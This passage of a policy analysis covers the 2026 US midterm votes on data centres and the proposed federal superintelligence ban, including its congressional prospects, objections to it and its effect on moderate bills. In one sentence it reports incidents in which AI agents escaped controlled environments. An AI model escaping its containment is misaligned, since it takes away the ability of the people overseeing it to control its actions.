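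The local ballot measures are better evidence, since people voted directly on restrictions. Reports disagree on how many there were:

| Source | Measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Engadget, early on 4 November | 45 | 33 restrictions passed, 6 ahead, 1 failed, 5 without results |
| Chen, citing Ballotpedia's 4 November count | At least 50 in all of 2026 | 46 of the 47 decided favoured limits |
| FOX 2 Detroit, citing Rosebud Consulting | Not given | 44 restrictions approved |
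| National Law Review, after all the votes were in | 41 in 10 states | 40 favoured limits |

Voters probably decided against data centres on 40 of 41 ballot measures, the figure given in the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). This is the best available count because it covers a single election day and includes every result. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* was published while some places were still counting, and Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) includes votes from earlier in the year. The total in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) is harder to reconcile, perhaps in part because sources differ on what counts as a data-centre measure. All four report the same exception, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, where voters declined to require extra review of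 large industrial projects.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters rejected data-centre development overall, and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. The projects failed despite spending by technology companies and their allies. A campaign group cited in the article estimates that they outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, though that figure may be too high.

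Many headlines called the data center ballot results bans, but the most common measure was a cap on electrical demand, typically 25 megawatts. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted at least six outright bans in its early tally, and some places adopted moratoria as short as 180 days. Voters supported caps about as strongly as complete bans. In Ohio, Trenton approved a 25-megawatt limit with 80 per cent of the vote, while Urbana and Hubbard approved complete bans with 76 and 77 per cent.

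Voters accepted the 25-megawatt limit even though critics complain that it has no clear technical basis and is difficult to measure, much as critics of SB 1047 complained about 10^26 operations. This is evidence against the argument that technical thresholds put the public off. However, a megawatt limit has an advantage over a compute limit because residents can connect a large power demand with their own electricity bills.

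Those bills were one of the main reasons people gave. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that residents also worried about noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about projects. In a June poll described by RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, only 14 per cent gave a negative view of AI itself as their top concern about data centres. Opposition to AI and to data centres does overlap, since CBS found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby. But most of these votes were about a building near someone's home, so supporters of a superintelligence ban cannot count on all of them.

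The measures have also had little effect on the industry so far. WVXU reports that Ohio projects that already have permits will largely go ahead. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* says that more than 300 local bans nationwide have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. Companies expect to bring 38 gigawatts online by 2027. The restrictions may help owners of existing sites by reducing competition and raising rents. Later projects will have more trouble, and an Ohio group is collecting signatures to put a ban on large data centres in the state constitution.

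### Why local success has not reached Congress

A citizen in Ohio who wants a data-centre ban can collect signatures and put it to a vote. The United States has no national ballot initiative, so a federal ban has to get past committees, a likely Senate filibuster and the president, any of which can stop it.

The superintelligence bills had not got past the first of these steps by early November. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House version was with the Oversight and Government Reform Committee and the Senate version with the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee. Republicans control both committees until the new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then, including Sanders's data-centre moratorium, lapses and would have to be reintroduced. These bills are very unlikely to pass in the last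 weeks of December.

The new majorities will make hearings easier to get, because Democrats will chair the committees. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original sponsor, said a pause and a superintelligence ban should top the party's agenda from day one. Wu (2026) had reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives wanted presidential candidates to take up the issue too. But a ban would need Republican votes to beat a filibuster or override a veto. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and he remains president until January 2029.

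Congress has so far responded to anger over data centres with a milder measure than a ban. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and protect households from paying for data centres' electricity. The bill addresses the concern voters mentioned most, but it would not stop construction, and the Senate has yet to vote on final passage.

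Delay could hurt a ban's chances in the long run. *The Closing Window* argues that as businesses, armies and individuals come to depend on AI, the immediate drawbacks of restraining it will become more visible, and the public may turn against restraint. Job losses or serious misuse could instead push opinion toward restraint. To reduce political opposition, the paper suggests letting people keep using existing systems. Sanders and Casar's pause partly does this by exempting the deployment of models that are already public.

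### From slogan to statute

When Sanders announced the bill, he asked for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he described as "an artificial mind smarter than any human". The bill added a cabinet department, a board of expert advisers, monitoring of advanced models throughout their life cycle, approval before deployment, export controls, prison sentences and a procedure for dissolving companies. It also banned systems with any of six precursor traits.

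The additions make the ban broader and easier to enforce, but they also give its supporters far more to defend than one sentence. The headline of Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gave the prison terms as much prominence as the pause.

The new department could drive away some of the conservatives the bill's slogan attracts. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), conservatives who had heard about present problems and future risks grudgingly accepted government regulation. Because they mistrusted bureaucracy, they were more receptive to specific interventions than to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce rules competently. Message tests are better at finding reactions than at measuring how common they are, but these reactions are a stronger argument for a short, specific ban than for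 a bill that creates a large agency.

A ban can also lose force while it is still officially in place. After Abbott halted data-centre permits in Texas, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and officials then shut down the automatic system responsible. The Sanders-Casar pause could also weaken, because the secretary of the new department could raise its compute threshold every year. An administration that wanted the pause to end could raise the threshold to 10^28 operations, which would leave almost everybody free to continue.

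New York's legislators also dropped the RAISE Act's ban on risky releases during negotiations. Khanna's planned bill is already weaker than the permanent ban he co-sponsored, because it would forbid self-improving models only until safeguards exist.

A ban is easier to defend once it has passed, because the public would readily notice a repeal, while few would notice if Congress cut audits from twice a year to once. Voters in one Kansas community passed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. Congress can't protect its own laws this way, since a later Congress can always repeal them.

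### The case against a federal ban

Opponents argue that an American ban would let China take the lead in AI. Sanders replies that the two countries can negotiate, as Ronald Reagan did with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons, and the bill would require the government to seek agreements.

A country that thinks the risk of losing control outweighs the benefits of superintelligence does better by stopping if its rival has stopped. If its rival continues, stopping alone leaves much of the danger and gives up the benefits, so the country may prefer to continue. Both outcomes can be stable, and which one happens depends on whether each country trusts the other to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising and that this leaves more room for cooperation, but acknowledges that greater concern does not necessarily change policy.

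The objection is therefore strong against a permanent American ban that applies whatever China does. It is weaker against a ban that depends on a treaty, but inspectors would then have to be able to detect secret training runs.

**Lost benefits.** Sceptics of regulation say AI is already speeding up drug discovery, widening access to medical and legal expertise, and letting small firms do work that once required large ones. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83 per cent called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. In the institute's press release, Stephen Fry answers that people can get the most from AI without superintelligence. This is a good defence of the ban itself, but not of the pause, which would stop companies from improving many of the systems people already use.

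The bill's definitions are vague, and a legislator who can't tell whether it would outlaw today's chatbots has an easy reason to vote against it. Most of the vagueness comes from the precursor traits. The sponsors could remove or narrow them, but the bill would then give less early warning.

**Criminal penalties.** Opponents can present the bill as a threat to researchers because the maximum sentence is 20 years, especially since it applies to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Sponsors could reduce the sentence or limit it to deliberate violations without changing what the bill forbids. That would weaken deterrence somewhat, but this is probably the easiest of the four objections to meet.

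The fear behind the bill is also less common than other worries about AI. In an October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, while 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. A legislator could reasonably decide that a bill on jobs or electricity would please more people.

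### The effect on moderate bills

A demand for a ban could help moderate rules by making them look reasonable, which social scientists call a positive radical flank effect. The threat of a ban could also make companies more willing to accept milder rules. If a ban would cost a company $100 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of passing, a moderate law that removed that risk would be worth up to $1 billion to the company. At a 0.1 per cent chance, the law would be worth up to $100 million. Because Trump is opposed, the chance of a federal ban is probably small for now, so it gives supporters of moderate rules little leverage. Local data-centre bans are a more credible threat because voters are already passing them.

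The opposite could happen if opponents use the ban to discredit all AI regulation, or if its supporters refuse to vote for anything less. House Democrats could lose 41 members' votes and still pass a bill without Republican votes. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which gives him some influence over how many defect. He has rejected merely slowing AI down, but he might still vote for a bill that did only that.

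The limited evidence mostly favours the first view. The AI Policy Institute's survey suggests that many people who would ban data centres would accept strong rules instead, so a campaign for a ban may recruit people whom a moderate bill can later satisfy. In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. However, they cited the same incidents that had prompted the proposed ban, in which AI agents escaped controlled environments, so the proposal itself may not have influenced them.

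Lau and colleagues report that a House caucus on AI safety formed in November to help write and advance bills, with leaders from both parties and more than two dozen members. Trahan's planned rules on recursive self-improvement would also bring the FRONTIER Act, a moderate bill, closer to addressing Casar's concerns, though Obernolte may withdraw his support over her changes. It is hard to say how much of this the ban caused, because the summer's break-ins and the Democrats' election victory would have pushed Congress in the same direction.
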